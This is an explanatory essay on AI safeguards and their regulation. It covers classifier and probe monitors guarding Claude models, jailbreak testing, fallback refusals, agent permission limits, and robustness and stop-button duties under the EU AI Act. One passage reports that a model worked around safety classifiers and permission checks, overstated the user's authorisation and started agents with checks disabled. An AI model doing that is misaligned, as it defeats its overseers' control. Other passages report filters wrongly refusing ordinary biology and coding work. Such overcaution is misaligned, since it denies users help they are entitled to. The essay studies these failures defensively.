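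This first design judged requests and answers separately. In later tests, Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, found exchanges disguised so that neither the request nor the answer looked suspicious alone. Disguising exchanges also made the model less accurate. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one technique cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. An attacker who got past the filter therefore received worse help, but the difference between the two techniques suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy less.

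The 2026 version replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request that led to it. This cost about 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, the researchers added a smaller classifier in front, which screens everything and sends about a tenth of the traffic to the larger one. The small classifier can be oversensitive because its alarms lead to a second check, not a refusal. It costs about a third as much per exchange as the large one, so its share of the total cost is

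(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/10) ≈ 77%.

Making the first stage cheaper was therefore the best way to save more.

To compare the designs, the researchers paid people to attack them by trying to extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk break if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Test queries | High-risk breaks | Breaks per million queries | Running cost (exchange classifier = 100) |
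|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 67 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 100 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 19 |

The exchange classifier seems to have halved the rate of breaks, but the numbers are small. If breaks were equally likely on every query to the first two designs, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 about one time in four. Testers also needed longer to find an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions, which is further evidence in its favour. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, whereas the four on the older design took an average of 27. The researchers changed the questions and the payments before testing the two-stage design, so its figures are harder to compare.

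### A monitor inside the model

The final design uses a linear probe as its first stage. A probe costs very little because it reuses activations that the guarded model calculates anyway. At each token it multiplies the activations *ψ* by learned weights *W*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total *z* to a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *W*ᵀ*ψ* + *b*.

A single odd token can produce a very high value, so during training the researchers average *z* over a sliding window of tokens. Suppose the window holds 16 tokens, of which one has a *z* of 8 and the rest −4. On its own, the odd token would give a probability above 99.9%. The average is

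(8 − 15 × 4) / 16 = −3.25,

which gives less than 4%. The probe therefore learns to respond to a run of suspicious text. This is the same idea as requiring three flags in five camera frames before abandoning a landing.

A probe depends on the internal values of one particular model, so developers have to retrain and retest it whenever that model changes. With runtime assurance on the X-62A, by contrast, engineers could rewrite the agent every day without changing the safety trips. But a probe may detect some disguised requests, because the model has to interpret a request before it can answer it. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers detect partly different signs of harm, so the second stage combines the two.

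The researchers ran the finished system on real traffic without letting it act. It flagged 0.05% of that traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 version, and cost less than a fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier. If the older design still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the new one would add a little under 1%, though this estimate is rough because the two systems guarded different models.

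In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. This is a good result, but attackers who put in more effort might still find one. The two-stage design without probes had also passed the paid tests by that standard, but experts outside the programme then broke it with much effort and automated tools.

### Which requests Fable 5 hands over

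Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but more filters. Only approved organisations may use Mythos 5. Anthropic described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one. When a classifier detected a request in one of these areas, Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

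The biology filter deliberately covered most of the subject. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It changed its approach partly because its newest models had outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, without being trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

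Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate for any one user can differ greatly from that average. If biologists accounted for 4% of sessions and tripped the filter in every one, and nobody else ever tripped it, the average would be 4%. The newsletter article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers found large differences between subjects. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI, another tester, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

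Ordinary users also noticed false trips. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the system switched to Opus 4.8 when a reporter asked how misinformation about cancer spreads online and what the main types of cancer are. The switch was unnecessary, but the reporter still got an answer from a slightly weaker model.

A safeguard that restricted help with developing advanced language models was hidden at first, and users objected when they learned of it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and decided to make the safeguard visible. Hiding when a safeguard trips may slow down someone probing for its limits, but it leaves honest users unable to tell a weak answer from a deliberate restriction.

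### What later versions changed

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's filters and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The controls required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, but it could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

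Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass had exposed little, because Opus 4.8 and several other less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and the bypass reached only into the "safety margin". This margin is a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter still gains nothing dangerous. It serves the same purpose as setting the vessel's trip point several degrees below 100 °C, although nobody can measure the distance to danger as they can with temperature. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

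In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests, mainly on everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. The company checked that the new classifier generally still caught harmful requests, but it didn't publish a rate of missed detections. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the drop in fallbacks came from the classifier becoming more accurate rather than more permissive.

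Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives reductions of 85% for biology and, for some users, roughly 60% for cybersecurity. The biology figure probably repeats the August improvement, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model describes its biological safeguards as the same as Fable 5's. Part of the cybersecurity reduction came from changing what is forbidden. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. Its filters still trip more often than Opus 5's.

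Fable 5.2, released in November, still has strong filters for both subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations with legitimate work in these areas to apply for Mythos instead. Checking who the user is can answer questions that no classifier can answer from the text, such as whether someone asking about a toxin is a drug developer.

### Whether the weaker model is a safe fallback

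Handing a request to a weaker model protects people only if that model is unable or unwilling to do the harm. There is some evidence that this works for cyberattacks. The *System Card* reports tests in which Fable 5.1's classifiers tripped consistently on cyber tasks, so the system performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion holds as long as the classifiers trip, and users still face any risk that Opus 4.8 already poses.

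The fallback can also behave worse than the model it replaces. Anthropic ran about 720 automated investigations of the complete system and found slightly more undesirable behaviour on several measures, because the older models follow the company's rules less reliably. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. A weaker model can limit the damage an attack does while making the attack easier, so developers need to test the fallback as thoroughly as the main model.

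When a filter trips on harmless work, the loss depends on how the software handles it. Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. Developers who connected their programs directly to Fable 5 received a refusal unless they had enabled the fallback. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Vals AI measured 93% accuracy with the fallback and 56% when it counted refusals as failures. A program that does not detect a refusal could also store it as the answer, much as Ariane 5's main computer treated diagnostic data as measurements.

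In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch was recorded in a separate log but not shown in the answer. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 had done some or all of the work. The two sets of tasks were different, so the fallback may explain only part of the gap. The *Cage* post gives a cleaner comparison because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cyber filters tripped on tasks unrelated to cyberattacks.

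### Numerical limits on agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running programs, editing files, sending messages or buying goods. Many of these actions can be counted or priced, so ordinary output bounds are possible again. Software outside the model can cap the agent's spending, its actions per minute and its total number of steps. Permissions, such as a list of folders the agent may open, are just as exact, although they are not ranges.

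Small permitted actions add up, as with MCAS and repeated insulin doses. Forty purchases of £50, for example, cost £2,000. Agents can also start other agents, so the limit has to cover the whole group. If each agent may take 100 steps and the first starts 20 others, the group can take up to 2,100 steps.

A step limit restricts how long a task can run but doesn't restrict what the model achieves in that time. ExploitBench, a test in the *System Card*, asks a model to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. With its filters off and a limit of 300 turns per run, Mythos 5.1 gained the ability to run any code it chose in 222 of 410 runs. The limit worked as designed but didn't prevent these attacks, and a much lower one would also have stopped the model from completing long harmless tasks.

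Permissions can also fail if the agent finds a way around them. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of its models, it found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started further agents with the permission checks turned off. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.

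These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). A long task may need hundreds of completions. If the rate were just under 0.01% and the cases were independent, almost 2% of tasks with 200 completions would include one. The true share may be far lower, since Anthropic gives only an upper limit and such cases probably cluster in difficult tasks. The figure also excludes any cases the monitoring missed. The agent should therefore not be able to change its own limits or decide whether somebody has approved an action. The software that enforces the limits should verify the approval.

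Even perfectly enforced permissions can allow harm, because each check covers one action and the harm may come from a combination of actions. Suppose an office agent is allowed to read customer records, write summaries and send email to outside addresses, all as part of its job. If it emails a summary of the records to the wrong person, it leaks private data even though each step was permitted.

One remedy is to make the agent's permissions depend on what it has already done. After opening a confidential file, the agent could lose permission to send anything outside the company until a person approves. This rule will block some harmless messages, and it works only if the software also tracks copies of the file, because the agent may have saved the contents under another name.

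Stopping an agent can be harmful too. An agent that reaches its step limit while reorganising a database may leave only half the records in the new format. Engineers can create a safe state by having the agent work on a copy, which replaces the original only when the whole task is complete.

### The Article 5 test for image generators

Article 5 of the EU AI Act lists prohibited practices. The European Union amended it in July 2026 to cover AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. Providers may put some of these systems on the market only if the safeguards are good enough.

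According to Recital 12 of the amending regulation, the ban covers every system that its provider intends for making such material. It also covers a general image generator if the prohibited output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but create no duties themselves.

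The recital's examples of safeguards include runtime guardrails on prompts, content classification and filtering, cleaning the training data, and training the model to refuse. A provider may choose among them. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider has to account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them that need no significant technical modification.

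Because of this last point, an external filter protects a downloadable model less well than an online service. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer may be able to delete the filter in a minute. The model's provider would probably have to rely more on cleaning the training data and on refusal training. Under the recital, a provider's duties after someone reports a bypass depend partly on how the model was released.

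The recital sets no maximum error rate. A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts still lets 10,000 through if users make ten million. Whether that is a sufficient reduction will depend on what the best available filters can do, so a safeguard that is adequate now may become inadequate as filters improve.

A general robustness duty, such as the one in Article 15, requires a high-risk system to keep working properly despite errors, faults and attacks. The Article 5 test prohibits a specific output, whether or not the system is high-risk. An image generator could be accurate, stable and secure and still be illegal because it produces this material on request. The test also makes providers responsible for addressing deliberate misuse by customers. Customers have a narrower duty, because the ban applies to them only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

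This test does not apply to Fable 5's fallback, because Article 5 does not cover answers on biology or hacking. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its compliance framework's two cyber-risk tiers, and the *System Card* describes the additional cyber filters as the company's choice.

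## The EU AI Act: what Article 15 asks of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans the practices listed in Article 5 and sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device or a lift. It can also qualify because Annex III lists its purpose, such as scoring people's credit, sorting job applications or prioritising emergency calls.

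Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It sets no trip point, braking limit or response time, because it has to cover systems as different as lift door controls and credit scoring.

### What binds and what is optional

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under its fourth paragraph, which covers robustness, these systems "shall be as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system and in its surroundings. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own names, must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Robustness "may be achieved" through technical redundancy, which "may include" backup or fail-safe plans.

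In EU law, "shall" creates a duty and "may" gives permission. A provider must therefore take measures to make its system resilient, but it can choose which ones. A fail-safe plan is optional, because a provider can achieve robustness without redundancy, or through redundancy that doesn't include a fail-safe plan.

The AI Act describes range-based shutdown only in Recital 75. One of the recital's examples of a technical solution is a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when certain anomalies occur or when the system operates outside "certain predetermined boundaries". Like any recital, it creates no duty of its own. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Nilsson case of 1998 that a law's preamble has no binding force and can't justify departing from the law's provisions. A regulator therefore couldn't penalise a provider merely because its system has no automatic shutdown.

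In practice, though, a provider may find it hard to justify omitting this option. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art. If nearly every maker of AI-based gas detectors included a cheap, effective automatic shutdown, a maker that left it out would have to explain how its detector was still as resilient as possible. Recital 75 would count against that maker, because it shows that the legislators saw such a mechanism as a normal way to meet the duty.

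It is unclear how strict the duty is, since an "appropriate" level sounds lower than "as resilient as possible". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) treats the first phrase as a general principle and the second as its specific meaning for robustness. Taken literally, the second phrase would require the greatest possible resilience at any cost. But the paper also points to Article 9, which lets providers balance different measures and leave an acceptable residual risk. The two phrases would therefore often lead to the same result, but if a provider knew of a cheap improvement to a system that was already acceptably safe, only the stricter phrase would require it.

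### Redundancy and stopping

Article 15 treats a fail-safe plan as a kind of redundancy, but engineers usually separate the two. Redundancy keeps a system running after a fault, which Stolte and colleagues call fail-operational behavior, while a fail-safe system stops. Recital 75 follows the engineers' usage and describes a fail-safe plan as a safe interruption.

The difference matters because backup copies protect against only some faults. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, gives the example of a system that helps police detect false crime reports. Its provider runs it in several data centres so that a failure in one doesn't interrupt the service. But every centre runs the same model, so if one copy labels a genuine report as false, the others will too. Ariane 5's two identical units failed in the same way as each other for the same reason.

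Stopping also fits awkwardly with another part of Article 15, which requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, and a system that has stopped isn't achieving it. Recital 75 still makes it reasonable to count a safe interruption towards robustness, but a monitor with frequent false trips could keep a system from performing consistently.

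### How the fallback plan became a recital

The idea goes back to the 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, in which an expert group appointed by the European Commission called for a fallback plan. As Nolte and colleagues describe it, the system could switch from a statistical method to fixed rules or bring in a human. This is closer to an insulin pump returning to a preset rate than to a machine shutting down.

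The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI came closer to a range check. It gave the example of a driverless car that stops operating when visibility is so low that its sensors may become unreliable. The White Paper treated this as a form of human oversight, because people impose the constraint while designing the system. An engineer who sets a visibility limit exercises a kind of control, but long before the car encounters those conditions.

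The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. Its draft of Article 15 required systems to be resilient and mentioned redundancy and fail-safe plans as options. The matching recital did not mention boundaries. During the negotiations, the legislators made the general duty stricter by requiring systems to be as resilient as possible and adding a duty to take technical and organisational measures. They put the boundary example, the law's most concrete description of a shutdown, in the recital, which is not legally binding.

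Nolte and colleagues quote the Commission's impact assessment, which accepted that companies would have to make sure their products worked even without a robustness rule. The assessment justified the rule as a way to make "substandard operators" improve. That works only if regulators can recognise a substandard system, which is difficult if the law sets no measurable minimum.

The 2021 draft also separated robustness from cybersecurity. In the final text, paragraph 4 covers a false reading from a worn sensor, and paragraph 5 covers the same reading if an attacker caused it. Paragraph 5 requires systems to be "resilient" but not "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues suggest that the lower standard reflects a provider's limited control over attackers. A range check receives the same number whether the cause is wear or an attack, so an engineer has to design for both paragraphs.

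### Making a boundary checkable

Other articles require providers to record much of what a regulator would need to judge a boundary. Suppose an AI system uses several sensors to estimate the concentration of a flammable gas, as a percentage of the lowest concentration that can explode, and shuts the plant down when the estimate reaches 20%.

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has defined in advance. These thresholds are limits on error rates, not trip points. For example, the provider might require the system to detect 99.9% of dangerous leaks within five seconds. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need to run about 3,000 simulated leaks without a miss.

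The technical documentation under Article 11 has to cover how the system works, how people monitor and control it, and how the provider tested it. An inspector can then ask why the limit is 20% and not 40%. The European Union's July 2026 amendment allows small and mid-sized companies to provide a simplified version of this documentation.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, including those that help identify dangerous situations. A shutdown at 20% would clearly be such an event. However, a log of shutdowns alone would show false trips but not missed leaks, which leave no entry. For investigators to find missed leaks, the provider would also have to store readings below 20%.

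Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the tested level of robustness and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For example, the plant's operator needs to know if damp air makes the gas sensors read low.

None of these articles prescribes a safety margin, a maximum response time or a rule for restarting. A provider could fully document a badly chosen limit, and an authority would have to notice the mistake in the documentation.

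### The human stop button

Article 14, on human oversight, is more specific. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people overseeing the system to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This duty is binding, whereas automatic interruption appears as an example in a recital.

The two protect against different failures. A person can stop a system for a reason that no engineer anticipated, such as a robot picking up the wrong object. An automatic monitor reacts only to the quantities it measures, but it does so quickly and without getting tired. If the gas in the example rises from 20% by 2 percentage points a second, an operator has

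(100 − 20) / 2 = 40 seconds

before it can explode. At 20 points a second, the operator has 4 seconds, which is too little for someone who first has to notice the alarm and work out what it means. Boeing relied on a similarly fast response from 737 MAX pilots.

AESIA recommends combining the two. The system alerts the responsible staff, and if nobody responds within a time the provider has established as safe, it shuts down automatically. Lane-keeping cars follow the same sequence when they prompt the driver to take over. For the slow gas leak, the provider might allow staff 15 seconds to respond. For the fast one, the system would have to skip the alert and shut down at once.

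AESIA's guide goes further than the Act. In it, AESIA interprets Recital 75 to mean that a system must be ready to interrupt its operation in a controlled way whenever its provider cannot adequately guarantee robustness. The guide is not legally binding, so a Spanish provider could choose another method, but would be wise to have a good reason, since AESIA also supervises AI in Spain.

Article 14's stop button requirement may lead providers to add automatic shutdown as well, because they already have to work out what a safe halt looks like. The Ariane 5 and insulin pump cases show that this can be the hardest part of the design. Adding a sensor and a limit to trigger the same halt may then take comparatively little work.

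### When the monitor is itself high-risk

A monitor that uses AI may itself be a high-risk system. Under the Act's rules on products, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Those laws must also require an independent body to assess the product.

A safety component is meant to reduce risks to people or property, or would endanger them if it failed. The July 2026 amendment clarified the first half of this definition, which the Act calls a safety function. Whether a component has a safety function depends on the purpose the provider intends. Functions that serve only comfort, efficiency or convenience don't qualify unless their failure would put people in danger.

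Most learned monitors on physical products would fit this definition. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of an AI system that triggers a "safe stop" when dangerous conditions arise. They also list a camera system that stops or slows a robot when a person enters its work area, an AI system that shuts down equipment when it detects gas, and an AI system that supervises another safety component.

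The Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version after receiving comments. The draft predates the amendment by two months, so it contains the old definition. But its interpretation of a safety function uses nearly the same words as the amendment, so the safe-stop example is probably still valid. One example is now less straightforward because the amendment moved the detailed requirements for AI in machinery, such as robots, into machinery law.

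Under the second half of the definition, a system can be a safety component even if its provider never meant it to protect anyone. The Commission's example is an AI system that makes a household gas boiler more efficient. If a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, the system is a safety component. The draft counts false alarms and late responses as malfunctions, as well as missed detections. A monitor that wrongly stops a product could therefore qualify on this ground if stopping is dangerous, as when an insulin pump stays off all night.

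A simple threshold would probably not have to meet these requirements, because the Act covers only systems that infer their outputs from their inputs. Nolte and colleagues say that software following rules written by human experts lacks this ability. If a manufacturer replaces a fixed gas alarm with a learned one that recognises leaks earlier, the new alarm may therefore have to meet all the high-risk requirements, which could discourage some improvements. But there is a good reason to treat learned monitors more strictly. They can be far less accurate on new data than on their training data, and a fixed threshold doesn't fail in this way.

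Article 15 then also requires the learned monitor to be as resilient as possible. If its provider adds a second learned monitor to supervise the first, the second is also a safety component. The provider can end this chain of monitors with something simple enough to verify, such as a fixed limit or a mechanical relief valve.

### When the duties begin

Article 15 does not apply yet. High-risk uses listed in Annex III must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028. The European Union postponed these deadlines from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

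If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This could discourage safety improvements, because a manufacturer that adds an automatic shutdown to an old model might have to bring the whole system into compliance, while one that leaves the model alone would not.

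Article 15 may also apply only in part to some products. Under a new paragraph in Article 2, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements where the product's own safety law gives equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission has to specify these cases by 2 August 2027, a year before the requirements for products begin to apply. These cases may include medical devices, so the maker of an AI-controlled insulin pump may not know which robustness rules it has to follow until August 2027.

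This power covers only the laws in Section A of Annex I. Cars, aircraft and now machinery are in Section B, where Article 15 takes effect only through each sector's own rules. Separately, products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count as complying with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but their providers still have to demonstrate robustness.

### The missing robustness standard

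The AI Act relies on technical standards to turn general duties into testable requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft these standards, and the Commission then checks whether they match the law. A standard becomes a harmonised standard once the EU's Official Journal cites it, and a provider that follows it is then presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

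The standards bodies finished the AI Act's quality management standard first, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. Digital Policy Alert records that it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which covers how a company organises its development, documentation and controls, so a company could follow it exactly and still choose a trip point that is too high.

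Standards work on robustness is much further behind. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) listed accuracy and robustness as separate subjects and set a deadline of 31 August 2025. The drafters had first covered both in one document, prEN 18229-2, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. By July 2026 that number belonged to a draft on transparency, and the list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, included no part on robustness.

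On 4 August 2026 the drafters started two new projects, for accuracy and robustness. DIN shows a start date for the robustness part, prEN 18229-5, but no draft. The project thus began almost a year after the deadline for finishing it. Entries from DIN, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) give these stages for the standards that matter most for shutdown limits:

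| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Harmonised, applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft sent out for comment on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project started on 4 August 2026 |
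| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project started on 4 August 2026 |

Catalogue entries for standards can be inconsistent. In November 2026, DIN still listed prEN 18229-2 as "Accuracy and robustness", although the summary under that title described a standard on transparency.

The robustness project began 16 months before Article 15 starts to apply to Annex III uses. In that time, the drafters have to write the text, collect comments, revise it and approve it, and the Commission has to review it. The quality management standard took three months just to go from adoption to legal effect. The Commission's request for standards expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it, as it did in 2025 when the work fell behind.

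If the standard comes too late, providers still have to comply, but they will have to find their own way to show that their systems are robust enough. For some products, the delay also rules out self-assessment, which is cheaper. The EU's toy safety law, for example, lets a manufacturer assess certain toys itself if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, the maker of a toy with a high-risk AI component can do so only if standards or the Commission's own specifications cover all the Act's technical requirements, including robustness. Otherwise, it has to involve an independent body.

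A finished standard may also be too general. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises the planned standards for covering all sectors without the detail that particular applications need. It proposes a general layer of principles and definitions, with separate standards for each field and a repository of tests that providers can update. For a range check, the general layer could require every provider to justify its safety margin and response time. The standard for gas detectors could then give figures for both, which would not apply to a system that ranks job applicants.

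### A credit score that passes every range check

According to Recital 75, high-risk systems must be robust because failures can affect safety and because wrong or biased outputs can harm people's fundamental rights. Range-based shutdown suits the safety risk much better than the risk to rights.

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, and lends to anyone who scores at least 0.90. One applicant's true chance of repaying is 0.93, but the model gives 0.86 because it has learned to lower scores for the applicant's district, where people of the same ethnic origin live. The bank turns the applicant away. The score of 0.86 is within the permitted range and isn't unusual, so neither a range check nor a test for unfamiliar inputs would stop it.

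To find the discrimination, the bank has to compare many decisions. Suppose two groups are equally likely to repay, but the model approves 60% of one and 50% of the other. With *n* applicants from each group, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / *n*) = √(0.49 / *n*).

If the monitor trips when the difference exceeds two standard errors, the bank needs 196 applicants from each group for even a 50% chance of a trip. By then the model has wrongly refused about 20 people. Unlike a gas monitor, which can trip before an explosion, this monitor can trip only after some of the harm has happened. Unequal approval rates can also have other causes, such as a difference in income, so somebody has to investigate each trip.

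The bank also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health and similar matters. The 2026 amendment lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data would not work.

Testing before release catches some errors. For the police system that detects false reports, AESIA suggests changing 5% of the words in a report at random and checking whether the classification stays the same. This would reveal a system that reacts erratically to a single word, but would miss one that consistently rates reports from one district as more likely to be false.

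One duty in Article 15 does fit decisions about people well. If a system keeps learning after its release, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. For example, a bank only finds out whether a person repays if it grants the loan. If its model wrongly refuses most people from one district, the bank collects little evidence that they would have repaid, and the error can persist through every update. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers may have to address such feedback loops even in models that have stopped learning, because the loops can reduce accuracy.

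### What halting does to the people waiting

Even when a monitor correctly finds a biased system, stopping it may do harm. A lending system has no obvious safe state. Refusing everyone deprives people of loans they need, and approving everyone puts some into debt they can't repay. The bank can postpone decisions and hand them to its staff, but only if it has enough of them. Suppose the system handles 2,000 applications a day and the staff can handle 300. After five days, the backlog is

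5 × (2,000 − 300) = 8,500 applications,

or about 28 days of work for the staff, much like the queue of requests from Waymo's cars during the power cut. A few weeks' wait for a loan may be tolerable. A system that ranks emergency calls would need a fallback within seconds, even if that only meant answering calls in the order they arrive.

It is often better to hold back individual decisions and keep the system running. AESIA gives the example of a system that ranks employees for promotion and may lack information about some of them. The system lists everyone with less information than average, so that staff can fill the gaps, and produces a second ranking that estimates the missing data. The principle is sensible, but a threshold set at the average will list about half the workforce if the amount of information varies evenly around it. A fixed minimum would flag fewer people and give staff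 time to check them properly.

Article 14 supports this approach because it also requires providers to enable people to disregard, override or reverse an output. A loan officer can correct one applicant's score without shutting down the lending system for everyone else. But the officer has to notice the error first, and may miss it because 0.86 looks like an ordinary score.

### "Fail safely" in the American framework

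In its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to demonstrate before deployment that a system is safe and can "fail safely", particularly when it operates beyond its "knowledge limits". NIST also asks them to measure response times to failures and to have ways to disengage or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use.

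The NIST framework is more specific than Article 15. It treats failing safely as something to demonstrate, not as one method among several. "Knowledge limits" also describes the weakness of learned models better than "predetermined boundaries" does, because an unfamiliar image may fall within every limit the engineers set. But the framework is voluntary, so an American company can ignore it unless a customer, a contract or another law requires it. Article 15 is binding on European providers once it applies. NIST also leaves each organisation to decide what counts as a safe failure, so the framework doesn't solve the bank's problem either.

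### The limits on trading algorithms

The EU's binding rules for stopping trading algorithms are much more detailed than Article 15. These rules, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, have applied since January 2018 to investment firms that trade with algorithms, whether or not the algorithms use AI. Annex III of the AI Act does not list trading, so the algorithms are not high-risk on that ground.

Before an order reaches the market, the firm's system must apply several output bounds. It must block orders priced outside a set range, block orders that are unusually large in value or volume, and limit the number of messages the firm sends to an exchange.

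The regulation also deals with repetition, which made the original limit on MCAS ineffective. After an algorithm has applied its strategy a set number of times, the system has to disable it until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If the largest permitted order is €500,000, each use of the strategy places one order, and the limit is 20 uses, the algorithm can trade at most €10 million before a person has to intervene. The firm's monitoring has to raise alerts within five seconds of the event.

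Finally, each firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. This human-operated stop has a defined effect, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act leaves the provider to work out what a safe halt involves.

The regulation prescribes the types of limit but leaves most of the values to the firm, because an order that is routine for a large bank could ruin a small one. Lawmakers could be this specific because prices, volumes and messages are easy to measure and an unexecuted order is easy to cancel. Engineers can set similar limits on the outputs of an AI system that controls a pump or a gas valve. With credit scores, the harm lies in how one applicant is treated compared with another, which a limit on individual scores can't detect.

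Stopping can also cause harm in trading. If an algorithm has bought shares and is about to sell them, the kill function cancels the sale and leaves the firm holding the shares, even if the price is falling. The kill function can't reverse completed trades, so the limits on each order have to prevent most of the damage before anyone uses it.

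## The EU Machinery Regulation: movement and safety limits for self-learning machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, comes closer than the AI Act to setting a binding limit on outputs. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 and requires machines that learn to stay within a defined task and movement space.

### What a learning machine may not do

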